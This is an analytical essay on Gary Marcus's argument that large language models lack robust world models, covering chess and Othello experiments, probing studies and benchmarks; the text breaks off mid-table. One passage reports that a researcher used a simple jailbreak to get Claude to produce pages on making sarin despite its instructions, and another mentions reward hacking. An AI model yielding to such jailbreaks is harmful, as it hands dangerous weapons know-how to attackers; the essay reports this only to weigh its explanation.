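# Gary Marcus's claim that large language models lack robust world models

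## What Marcus means by a world model

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. He has written about neural networks since 1992. He became widely known in 2023, when he sat beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a US Senate hearing and both men asked politicians to consider regulation (The Star, *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, 2025). His main technical criticism is that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, build no stable, updatable model of the world. He argues that this lack explains their made-up facts, illegal chess moves and unreliable reasoning.

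An LLM is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts well how a piece of text continues. To produce an answer, the network computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems, but it still produces answers one fragment at a time. No programmer writes a list of people and objects with their properties into the network. The dispute is over whether training produces something that serves the same purpose.

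### The definition and where it came from

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), Marcus defined a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of a set of entities within some slice of the world.

A traditional chess program illustrates persistence. Alan Turing's program of the late 1940s kept a record of which piece stood on which square and updated it after every move. The record persisted between moves, even when it was not in use. It also represented entities, such as a particular bishop or square, rather than the sequences of moves common in published games.

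Marcus has illustrated updating with a bookshelf. Someone mentions an empty shelf, puts two books on it, and then adds another. A listener who follows now pictures a shelf with three books and the rest of the room unchanged. Stability means that answers drawn from the record stay the same however the question comes up. Marcus's counterexample was Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020, which named the same band first as its favourite and then as its least favourite.

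A world model can be as simple as an ant's running estimate of its own position. In an example Marcus takes from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, a wandering ant updates this estimate as it moves and can then walk straight home.

The bookshelf and Meena examples both come from an older paper, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), which uses the psychologists' term "cognitive model". At a minimum, such a model holds some entities, some of their properties, and information about time and events, such as when one character met another and what each knew at that moment. His main example was Cyc, a knowledge base that Doug Lenat's team built by hand over decades. Cyc could reason about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from a list of time points and of who believed what at each. Marcus admired the inferences but was disappointed that engineers had typed in the model, because he thought a useful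 system would have to derive it from the text of the play.

Marcus's 2025 definition does not require a world model to be explicit, meaning that someone can point to it, read it and edit it, but much of the argument in the surrounding essay depends on that requirement. Marcus complains that nobody can point to the place inside an LLM where it stores its information about a given person. Yet he bases the case for the ant's model on what the ant does, without anyone having to find and read a variable inside it. If behaviour can establish that an ant has a model, it is hard to see why an LLM should have to meet a stricter test.

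### The predictive sense

Other researchers use the term for something else. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company around world models, described one as a system that "predicts what the world is going to be after you take an action". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things now called world models, and notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one implicitly.

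In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "world model" in this predictive sense, to mean any approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model.

The proof extracts the model by asking the agent questions. Suppose we want the probability that pulling a lever opens a door. Give the agent an either-or goal: press button A first and then see the door open at most *k* times in *n* pulls, or press button B first and see it open more than *k* times. A competent agent will press the button for the likelier branch. Repeat this for every *k*, and the point at which the agent switches from B to A lies close to the typical number of openings, which divided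 by *n* gives the probability. If *P* is the true probability, *n* the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible, the error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event that happens half the time and an agent at most 10% short of the best, that comes to about 0.11 at 50 sub-goals and 0.03 at 500.

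The theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes that the world has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the whole state and does not randomise. Cifuentes (2026) removed the last two assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough. The demanding competence condition remains. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from agents that care only about the immediate next step. They also say their theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

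Marcus answered this paper in a note to his 2025 essay. He found that it converged "to a degree" with his own argument, but his intuition was that such functions would not be enough for artificial general intelligence. He has in mind something closer to a physics engine, the part of a video game that stores each object with its position and motion. In the theorem, by contrast, a state is a bare label. A table recording that chess position 4,017 leads to position 9,266 would satisfy the theorem, but it has no representation of a bishop, and so no way to change one fact about the bishop and leave the rest alone. Marcus offers no proof for his intuition, and he concedes that any sort of model might fit under a broad enough reading of "state".

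Marcus was firmer about LeCun's project. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he wrote that a world model must be full of "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge" about time, space, people and objects. He expected another opaque network to fall short of that, however well it predicted.

### Where a model could sit

"LLMs lack world models" is ambiguous in another way, because an LLM has more than one place to keep a model.

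The trained weights store whatever the network has learned about the population of Togo or the novels of a given author, and in ordinary use a conversation does not change them. The network's activity, meaning the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, is specific to that text and can change with every sentence. Marcus's chess and story examples are mostly about using this activity to keep track of a changing situation. He mentions that Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt have argued that LLMs can encode small sets of simple propositions faithfully even when they do not decode them faithfully. He predicts that the encoding will fail too once the propositions become numerous and complicated.

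The system can also write down a world model as notes, a table, or a program that stores a game board and updates it. Such a model is as explicit as anything in classical software, and it lasts as long as the file does. Whether it counts as the LLM's own depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. In 2025 Marcus treated external tools such as web search as only a partial workaround.

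### Four claims and one argument

Marcus has made several claims about world models, and evidence against one may not refute another. The safest, from a 2025 essay, is that LLMs have "no explicit models of the world at all". This is close to true of the weights by construction, since nobody builds a database into them. In the same essay, he makes the much bolder claim that LLMs never induce proper models of anything. One good counterexample would refute this, and Marcus singles out a study of the board game Othello as a solid attempt to provide one.

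The essay's title makes a milder claim, that the models are not *robust*. This allows for partial models inside the network and makes the dispute one of degree: how reliable they are, on what tasks, and compared with whom. Marcus also predicted in 2020 that more data alone was "probably" not going to solve the problem. Five years later he no longer hedged, telling Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for a computing magazine, that adding data does not solve the core technical problems.

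Put together, the argument runs:

1. Reliable intelligence requires world models in Marcus's sense.
2. LLMs lack them.
3. More data and larger networks will not produce them.

So LLMs will stay untrustworthy.

The argument works only if "world models" means the same thing in both premises. If premise 2 is only that LLMs have no explicit models, then premise 1 must be that reliability requires explicit ones, and the ant is a problem for that claim. If premise 2 is that LLMs have no *reliable* models, it is a substantial claim that needs evidence, but premise 1 is then nearly a truism. The interesting version, between these two, is that reliability requires stable, updatable records of particular things, in whatever form, and that LLMs do not have them.

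### Does reliable intelligence need such models?

Marcus called premise 1 the most central claim of his 2020 paper. Scott Alexander doubts it even for people, suggesting in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that humans have only messy patterns of thought which, when they work well, approximate a world model. Marcus can accept some of this, since he already grants that human models are incomplete and often wrong. But if a messy approximation is good enough for people, a messy network might develop one too.

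Video games are a cleaner test of whether skill requires a world model. DQN, a DeepMind program, learned Atari games from the pixels and the score. It estimated how many points each joystick move would eventually bring and usually chose the move with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, DQN averaged 168 points against 31 for an expert human. The 2015 version reached 401, a figure that *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reproduces. Marcus accepts these results and agrees that DQN had no direct representation of the paddle, the bricks or the speed of the ball. So superhuman skill in a closed world does not require the kind of model Marcus means.

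His reply is that such skill breaks as soon as the world shifts, and he cites an experiment in which moving the Breakout paddle up a few pixels ruined play. Kansky, Silver and colleagues ran the experiment for *Schema Networks* (2017). The agent that failed was A3C, a later program of the same model-free type as DQN. With the paddle moved, A3C averaged 0.6 points, while their rival system, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, averaged 41.4 with no retraining. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests. They reported no score for A3C on the normal game, so the size of the fall is unknown, and its results varied by about 20 points either way. The rival system was also given ready-made objects, and when A3C received similar information, its average rose to 11.1.

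Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a newer and much broader test that does include DQN. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, they altered Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. Ordinary people who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of 15 altered games, while the deep-learning agents, including DQN, got worse on most of them. In Pong, agents had learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, so they played worse when the opponent was frozen.

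This is good evidence for Marcus's diagnosis of DQN but weaker evidence for his remedy. Agents that worked from a list of objects coped well with changes of colour, and one family of them lost only about 20% of its performance overall, but most changes to the gameplay still sharply reduced their performance. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent with no such list, stayed above expert-human level on average across the wider set of variations, even though it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison. Giving an agent a list of objects helps, but what it has learned about them seems to matter at least as much.

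Circularity is also a risk here. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) notes that the record Breakout score of 864 belongs to MuZero, which plans with a hidden model it learns through play. In 2020, Marcus considered whether MuZero's internal states might amount to a world model, but dismissed the idea because such systems transfer poorly to new circumstances. If poor transfer proves that a system has no world model, then the claim that systems cannot transfer without one cannot be proven false. Premise 1 needs a way to detect a world model that doesn't rely on the successful transfer the model is supposed to explain.

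The DeepMind theorem shows that an agent able to handle many long goals in the same world would need an accurate predictive model of it. DQN is trained for only one goal, the score, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and its brittleness is not surprising. The theorem supports the need for *some* model behind general competence, but not for one made of entities that anyone could look up.

### From missing models to unsafe AI

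Marcus thinks that lacking a world model makes LLMs fail to follow instructions, as well as give wrong answers. His example in the 2025 essay is Claude, Anthropic's LLM. Its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's conversation, included instructions not to help with chemical weapons. The safety researcher Adam Gleave reported that he got Claude to produce pages about making sarin with a simple jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat such rules. Marcus attributes the failure to a missing world model, saying Claude could not connect the words "biological weapons" to human biology or to a model of the conversation it was in. He made the same point to Hoffmann about instructions such as "don't lie".

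The explanation assumes that the rule failed because the system did not represent what the rule was about, but it could have failed for other reasons. A network might accurately represent that a request concerns nerve gas and still comply, because its training left the instruction weaker than its tendency to help, or because the attacker used wording that its safety training didn't cover. Attackers also extract records from ordinary databases by slipping commands into web forms, even though a database is as explicit as any model can be.

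The inference also assumes that better world models would make systems safer. Marcus acknowledged in a 2020 footnote that reliability is only one prerequisite of trust, along with values and good engineering practice. Richens and colleagues see a safety benefit in world models that people can extract from an agent and use to check its plans. But they also argue that the model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long-horizon goals, which is when they expect problems such as reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in its objective, to become important.

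## Whether mistakes show that a world model is missing

Most of Marcus's evidence that LLMs lack world models consists of their mistakes. He finds a question that any competent person would get right, shows an LLM getting it wrong, and concludes that the system has no model of the subject. For example, he argues that ChatGPT has no proper model of chess because it jumped a queen over a knight, which a system with a proper model would never do.

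The logic is valid, so the argument depends on its first step. That step holds only if the world model is complete and the system uses it correctly every time, and Marcus himself says that world models can be incomplete and partly wrong. An LLM might represent the chessboard well but leave out some rule about check. It might also have the rule but still answer from habit, as people do when they write last year's date in January. On a question of fact, it might lack the answer and guess because its training rewarded answers over admissions of ignorance.

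These explanations imply different patterns of error. If the model is incomplete, the errors should cluster on the same points however the question is worded. If the system has a model but doesn't use it, the errors should shrink when it has time to work through the problem. If the system is guessing, it should guess less when developers train it to abstain, even if it learns no new facts. If there is no model, the system should fail wherever memorised text doesn't help.

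Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and Marcus's frequent co-author, thinks a world model is a weak defence of an LLM that doesn't use it. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark extracted a rough map of the world's cities from an LLM's internal activity, but the map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis proposed a test, which Marcus published, of asking the LLM how far one of the misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one. If the answer doesn't match the faulty map, the LLM isn't using the map. Davis was willing to bet at long odds that the answer wouldn't match. Marcus concluded that a model the system can't use for other purposes hardly deserves to be called a model. That is reasonable for someone relying on the answers, but fixing a system that doesn't use its good model is a different task from fixing a system that has no model.

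### The catalogue

Marcus's early examples came from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It produced nonsense when prompted with a sentence about what would happen to toy soldiers if the glass bottle holding them broke. In another prompt, the speaker had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and GPT-2's output placed the clothes at the speaker's mother's house. In a third, two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen.

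In August 2020, Marcus and Davis published in *Technology Review* a similar set of failures by GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. One prompt described a dining table too wide for the living-room doorway. GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half and removing the top half, which would not widen the doorway.

By 2025 the systems had improved, and Marcus needed other examples. He played tic-tac-toe against Grok 3, xAI's LLM, using y and z in place of X and O. He won in four moves, and Grok kept playing after he had three in a row. He then won twice more. Marcus conceded that other models might do better at this game. He also reported that ChatGPT had called the comedian Harry Shearer British. Shearer was born in Los Angeles, according to the first page of his Wikipedia entry, which was presumably in the training data.

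The Shearer example is better evidence of a missing world model than the frog example. A wrong count could be an arithmetic error, but Marcus complains that ChatGPT may call Shearer British one day and American the next, depending on small details of context. That would be a failure of stability, which is part of his definition of a world model. The evidence would be stronger if he had asked the question a hundred times in different ways and reported the split.

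### Chess

Chess is Marcus's most detailed example. It has few rules, they haven't changed in a long time, and many web pages explain them. An illegal move is also clearly an error.

An LLM can get through the opening of a chess game without any representation of the board. It receives the game as a written list of moves. White has only 20 possible first moves, a handful of which are common, and the usual replies appear in thousands of published games. In a standard opening such as the Ruy Lopez, the correct next move is the most likely next piece of text. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and the LLM has memorized only a few of them. Marcus says that LLMs get lost at this stage and begin to make illegal moves.

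Playing badly against an LLM at chess can make it attempt an illegal move sooner. In *LLMs aren't world models*, the blogger yosefk describes making weak moves that an LLM would not have seen in opening books. At about move 10, the LLM tried to move a knight that wasn't there. In a repeat of the experiment a year or two later, an LLM went wrong by move 9.

In 2025 Marcus asked Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, to test o3, then one of OpenAI's newest reasoning models (LLMs trained to write out their working at length before they answer). Acher forced illegal moves after only four and six moves. In one game o3, playing White, tried to give check by capturing a knight with a pawn. But the pawn was pinned, meaning that it stood between the black queen and White's own king. Capturing the knight would have left that king in check, which the rules forbid.

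The notation for "pawn takes knight, check" doesn't show that the pawn is pinned. To see the pin, a player has to relate the pawn to two other pieces that the move doesn't mention, which is what a record of the board is for. Still, moving a pinned pawn is a different mistake from moving a knight that isn't there. Here o3 was right about where the pawn and the knight stood but missed the pin, as human beginners also do. So I would not put much weight on this mistake as evidence that o3 had no model of the board at all. It fits an incomplete model, or a hasty reading of a good one, at least as well.

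The case in which ChatGPT moved a queen over a knight is harder to interpret. ChatGPT had correctly explained to Marcus that a queen can't do this, but it made the move anyway in a reader's game. Marcus takes this as proof that an LLM can recite the rules without integrating them into a model, but a system that had the model and failed to use it would behave the same way.

In 2023, Marcus proposed a better test, in which someone plays 37 moves against ChatGPT, then stops and asks how many white bishops are left, or what became of a pawn that was captured a few moves ago. Published games don't contain questions in this form, and the answers would be more direct evidence of whether ChatGPT keeps a record of the game than the quality of its play is. Marcus conjectured that it couldn't answer reliably, but he reported no trials.

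### The reply from progress

In 2022, the essayist Scott Alexander pointed out that Marcus kept publishing lists of things an LLM couldn't do, and that the next version would then do most of them. Alexander gave a newer version six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and it got four unambiguously right, including the one about dry cleaning.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer to any given question had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but saw "zero qualitative change". Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a dead cow would be alive again, adding "Let's think step by step", a prompt then fashionable for improving its reasoning. GPT-3's output said that someone must first bury the cow and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the answer was nine months.

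Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander retested only the questions that the old version had failed, so he could detect improvements but not new errors. A system that got each question right half the time, at random, would seem to have fixed half its failures without having improved at all. When Davis reran the full set from *Technology Review*, he found a much smaller gain, and some answers had become worse.

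Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to succeed. The two men roughly agreed about what the next system would do, but disagreed about what its errors would mean.

For his second essay, at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that nobody thinks a five-year-old is missing the part of the brain that models the world; she does what adults do, only worse. In his view, pattern recognition gradually turns into world-modelling as a brain or network gets bigger and learns more. GPT-3 had about 100 billion parameters, its adjustable numbers. By a comparison that Alexander himself calls irresponsible, the human brain has 100 trillion. Poor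 reasoning by a network a thousandth of that size is little evidence of how a larger one would reason.

One child's answers to a short list of questions are only anecdotal, but they show that a score of 63% can't settle whether a system has a world model. GPT-3 and the child may still have failed for different reasons. A child who gets a question about dry cleaning wrong can usually still say where she left her shoes, so it would be more useful to compare GPT-3's pattern of errors with the child's than to compare their scores.

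Marcus has another answer to the objection that people make mistakes too: people are the wrong standard. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he said he had no interest in an artificial general intelligence that couldn't do arithmetic, because the promise of AI lies in combining a good scientist's causal reasoning with a computer's power. That is a sensible thing to want from a machine, but it doesn't show that language models lack world models, since people who make arithmetic mistakes still have them.

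In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reports that GPT-3 solved most of the problems GPT-2 had failed, and that GPT-4 solved most of the 15 problems Marcus then listed as failures of GPT-3. The new errors Marcus posted in early 2025 came from the free version of ChatGPT. Todd put the same questions to a reasoning model available to paying users, and it made none of those mistakes.

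Marcus relayed a suggestion that developers might have added his questions to their training data, which they keep secret. If so, a right answer to his question about the dry cleaner's shows only that the LLM has seen it before. That could explain why LLMs start getting a published question right, but not why they succeed on unpublished ones, so unpublished questions are a better test.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a test of this sort. The research group's software plays out games from six random opening moves and picks positions with a single best move, so the positions appear nowhere else. The LLM gets the position as a line of text and has to find that move. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best LLM score was below 40%. Five human players each tried about 20 puzzles. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75%, and a player rated 1700 got 47%. A score in the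 high thirties is well below a strong player's, but an LLM can't reach it by remembering published games, and guessing among the thirty or so moves available in a typical position would get about 3%.

Marcus can accept results like this without giving up his claim, because he says it was never about particular questions. He predicts that failures of the same general kinds will keep turning up, but any imperfect system will satisfy that prediction. A single new blunder was informative in 2020, when blunders were easy to find, but now we have to ask how often they happen.

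### Chess in late 2026

As recently as December 2025, *LLM Chess* (2025) reported that many leading models struggled to finish games or win consistently against an opponent that moved at random. In a tournament between LLMs earlier that year, the models followed sensible openings with serious errors, and The Spectator's *LLM chess* column called the play "woeful". Most of the games still ended in checkmate rather than disqualification.

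Language models have since become much better at chess. ChessBenchLLM's leaderboard from November 2026, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, records how often each model's first attempt at a move was legal. Its ratings approximate those of the chess site Lichess, and a program that moves at random has a fixed rating of 400. "Thinking" is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers, and the words in brackets show how much of it the testers allowed.

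| Model | Year | Games | Legal at first attempt | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2022 | 299 | 47.8% | −500 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 204 | 86.9% | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 2023 | 118 | 99.6% | 1643 |
| o3 | 2025 | 27 | 99.2% | 1334 |
| GPT-5 (no thinking) | 2025 | 54 | 91.2% | 220 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 2025 | 22 | 100.0% | 1085 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 2026 | 61 | 99.5% | 1996 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 2026 | 11 | 98.2% | 1867 |
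| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2026 | 13 | 99.8% | 2243 |

A rating of 2243 is that of a strong club player, but it is based on 13 games, and its margin of error runs from about 2040 to 2450.

Small error rates per move add up over a game. If errors were independent, a model whose moves are legal 99.5% of the time would attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of games in which it makes 40 moves. At 98.2%, it would do so in about half of them. No experienced player attempts illegal moves nearly that often, so Marcus's observation still holds in a weaker form.

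GPT-5 is the most informative case in the table. About one in eleven of its moves was illegal when it played without thinking, but it made no illegal moves in 22 games with thinking. A system with no usable information about how the pieces move shouldn't improve that much just from working longer. It seems much more likely that GPT-5 has a world model it wasn't using, although thinking also gives it somewhere to write down the board. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 text-completion model, writes out no working, yet it played more legally than GPT-4 and far better than the chat version of GPT-3.5.

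These figures address only part of Marcus's claim. ChessBenchLLM gives each model the current position and the full list of moves on every turn, and a second chance after an illegal attempt. A model can therefore do well without remembering anything from one turn to the next. The results show that leading LLMs can read a board and mostly follow the rules, but not whether they could keep track of the board for 37 moves and count the bishops.

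Models did worse on a separate benchmark, *ChessBench* (2026). Claude's July 2026 analysis of it, which argues Marcus's side, reports a "coherence" score, the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 led with 0.915, which means that at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest playing strength, at 1149, but ChessBenchLLM rates the same model above 2000. The two projects use different scales and procedures, but the gap is so wide that nobody should rely heavily on either number.

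The analysis concludes that LLMs lose track of the board, mainly because a Claude Opus model went from 8% legal moves to 73% when given a list of all the legal ones. I don't think this supports the conclusion. With the list, the model no longer has to work out which moves are legal, which is a separate task from remembering where the pieces are, as the analysis concedes at one point. The model also still made an illegal move 27% of the time with the list. Picking from a list doesn't require a model of a chessboard, so something else was also going wrong, perhaps in following instructions.

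In October 2026, Princeton researchers released Queen, a small language model with a board-reading network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero built into it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen has a grandmaster-level rating of 2697. Without the engine's network, the language model had a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games. This fits Marcus's view that language models should rely on a system built for chess to play it. But the result is weak evidence about what language models can learn by themselves, because this one had learned to put the engine's judgement into words and was then tested without the engine.

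### Objects and facts in late 2026

The short word problems about frogs and dry cleaners stopped being useful tests years ago, and researchers now give LLMs robots to control. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several language models control simulated bodies and a real four-legged robot, with controls ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. The choice of controls matters because when a model gives an instruction like "walk forward", other software handles the physics of balance.

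In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested language models on a simulated humanoid robot with ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Memorised answers aren't enough in an unfamiliar room, so a model that succeeds must have usable information about where things are and what its actions will do. A failure is harder to interpret, because bad vision or clumsy control could cause it as easily as a faulty internal model of the room.

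Factual errors remain common. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that can't answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In September 2026 the rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

Marcus attributes made-up facts to the lack of anything like a database inside the LLM. Neither of these systems has one, yet the newer one guessed far less often than the older. A model can lower its guessing rate by declining to answer whenever in doubt, but it then misses questions it would have got right. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy instead rose by four points while its guessing fell by almost half. Much of what looks like a missing world model in this area is therefore a tendency to answer even when unsure, which developers can evidently change. The Shearer problem is different, because an LLM that abstains when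 unsure may still give two confident and incompatible answers about the same person on different days. A test that scores each answer separately won't detect the contradiction.

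## Whether language models form world models inside their networks

An LLM's mistakes are only indirect evidence of what it represents, so researchers have also looked inside the networks. They have tested whether they can read information about the world from a network's activity, whether the network uses that information, and whether the information is coherent enough to answer new questions. Showing one of these does not establish the others. For example, people can read past rainfall from tree rings, but the tree does not use that record.

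### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player moves by placing a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change discs far across the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, such as E6. The network received no board or rules, and its only task was to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

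To find out whether the network represented the board internally, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small, separate classifiers. They ran the network on part of a game, copied the numbers it computed at one layer, and trained a probe to work out from them whether a given square was black, white or empty. Then they tested the probe on new games. Because the numbers also carry traces of the moves, an accurate probe might be working out the board by itself. To check for this, they trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network. It got 26.2% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% on the trained network, so the trained network had done most of the computation needed to work out the board.

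An intervention tests whether the network uses what the probe finds. Suppose E6 holds a white disc. Without changing the list of moves the network received, the researchers adjust its activity in small steps until the probe reads E6 as black, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network relies on the represented board, it should now predict the moves that are legal with a black disc on E6.

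The predictions closely matched the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, they contained 0.12 errors on average when checked against it, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, so no game in the training data could have supplied the answers. The average in those cases was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the network's numbers, got at least 20% of squares wrong. Neel Nanda explained why in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The network represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, but the researchers had been looking for black and white. Because the players alternate, the signal for "black" reversed on every turn. When Nanda looked for "mine" and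 "theirs" instead, linear probes were almost perfect. Reversing a single coordinate was often enough to flip a disc in the network's representation, though he checked this only on individual cases. Failing to find a representation is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks one, since researchers may be looking for it in the wrong form.

### Chess

In June 2025, Marcus wrote that Othello was the only solid case he had seen of a generative AI system reliably keeping and using a full world model of even modest complexity. As far as he knew, nobody had extracted such a model for a more complicated game.

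In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter network on text records of 16 million chess games that people had played online. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

Karvonen then deleted pieces from the network's representation of the board. He found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the signal for that piece from the network's activity, and sampled new moves. With the edit, 92% of the moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The unedited network's illegal moves usually moved the missing piece. The edits sometimes blurred the representation of neighbouring pieces.

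Marcus could still dispute the word "reliably". If errors were independent, a probe accuracy of 99.6% per square would mean at least one wrong square on nearly a quarter of boards, though the probe itself may cause some of those errors. But his statement that nobody had managed it for a more complicated game was out of date when he made it.

The same network also represented how strong the players were, which bears on the argument from mistakes. From a normal start, it beat the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish in 70% of games. When games began with 20 random moves, it won only 17%. When Karvonen added a signal for "strong player" to its activity, it won 43% of these games. He suggests that the random openings led the network to predict the moves of weak players. If so, the network could play better than it did, and much of its bad play was accurate imitation of bad players.

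### The map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied the internal activity of ordinary LLMs, mainly Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each network and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the resulting activity. On names the probes had not seen, the probe for the largest network explained 91% of the variation in position. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for places within New York City. Similar probes estimated when historical figures died (84%) and when songs, films and books came out (89%).

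Marcus and Ernest Davis had several objections, and the paper's own experiments answer some of them.

Marcus pointed out that researchers had drawn rough maps from simple statistics of text in 2009 and 2017. Gurnee and Tegmark cite this kind of work and reply that it covered a few hundred well-known cities, with fairly weak correlations. The precedent makes their result less novel, but it doesn't show that the network has no map, because a map learned from which names occur together is still a map if the network uses it as one.

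Davis noticed that longitude on the map runs from −180 to 180 degrees and does not join up at the ends as it would on a globe. But Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale when they trained the probe, so two islands on either side of the 180-degree line would appear at opposite edges of the map whatever the network represented. His objection therefore applies to the probe rather than to Llama-2.

The cities in the Atlantic are harder to dismiss, though the probe may partly explain them too. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out, then tested them on that country. The average error more than doubled, from 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to put the left-out places in the right direction from the rest of the world but in the wrong spot. They took this as weak evidence that the network represents location while the probe memorises how to convert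 it into human coordinates. Shared names could also put cities in the sea, because if the probe's input doesn't distinguish Birmingham, Alabama, from Birmingham, England, placing "Birmingham" between them gives the smallest squared error.

Marcus's main complaint was that a correlation with location is not a representation of location. The paper has some evidence on this from interventions. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that tracked time or place. Fixing one time neuron in the smallest Llama-2 at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. Switching off a space neuron made the network worse at completing phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in Europe". These results show that the network uses some of the information about time and place.

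Gurnee and Tegmark did not try Davis's test of asking the LLM how far away a misplaced city is. They also did not change a city's location inside the network to see whether answers about it changed. In the version of the abstract that Marcus quoted, they claimed "literal world models". In the revised version, they claim only the "basic ingredients of a world model", which is about as much as the experiments support.

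### Taxi routes and coherence

A system can make legal moves without any coherent world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns, each a thousand discs high. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

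Their tests examine longer continuations. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation should allow exactly the same continuations, while sequences that lead to different situations should differ in at least one legal continuation. The "compression" test checks whether the network accepts the same onward directions after two routes that reach the same street corner and have the same destination. "Distinction recall" measures how many of the real differences between two situations the network detects.

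Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for journeys between real taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. They trained one network only on shortest routes and another on random wanderings. Both scored very well on the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and probes recovered the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The researchers then created detours by sometimes replacing the network's predicted turn with a random legal one. They ran the same tests on two Othello networks from Li and colleagues, one trained on tournament games and the other on random games.

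| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
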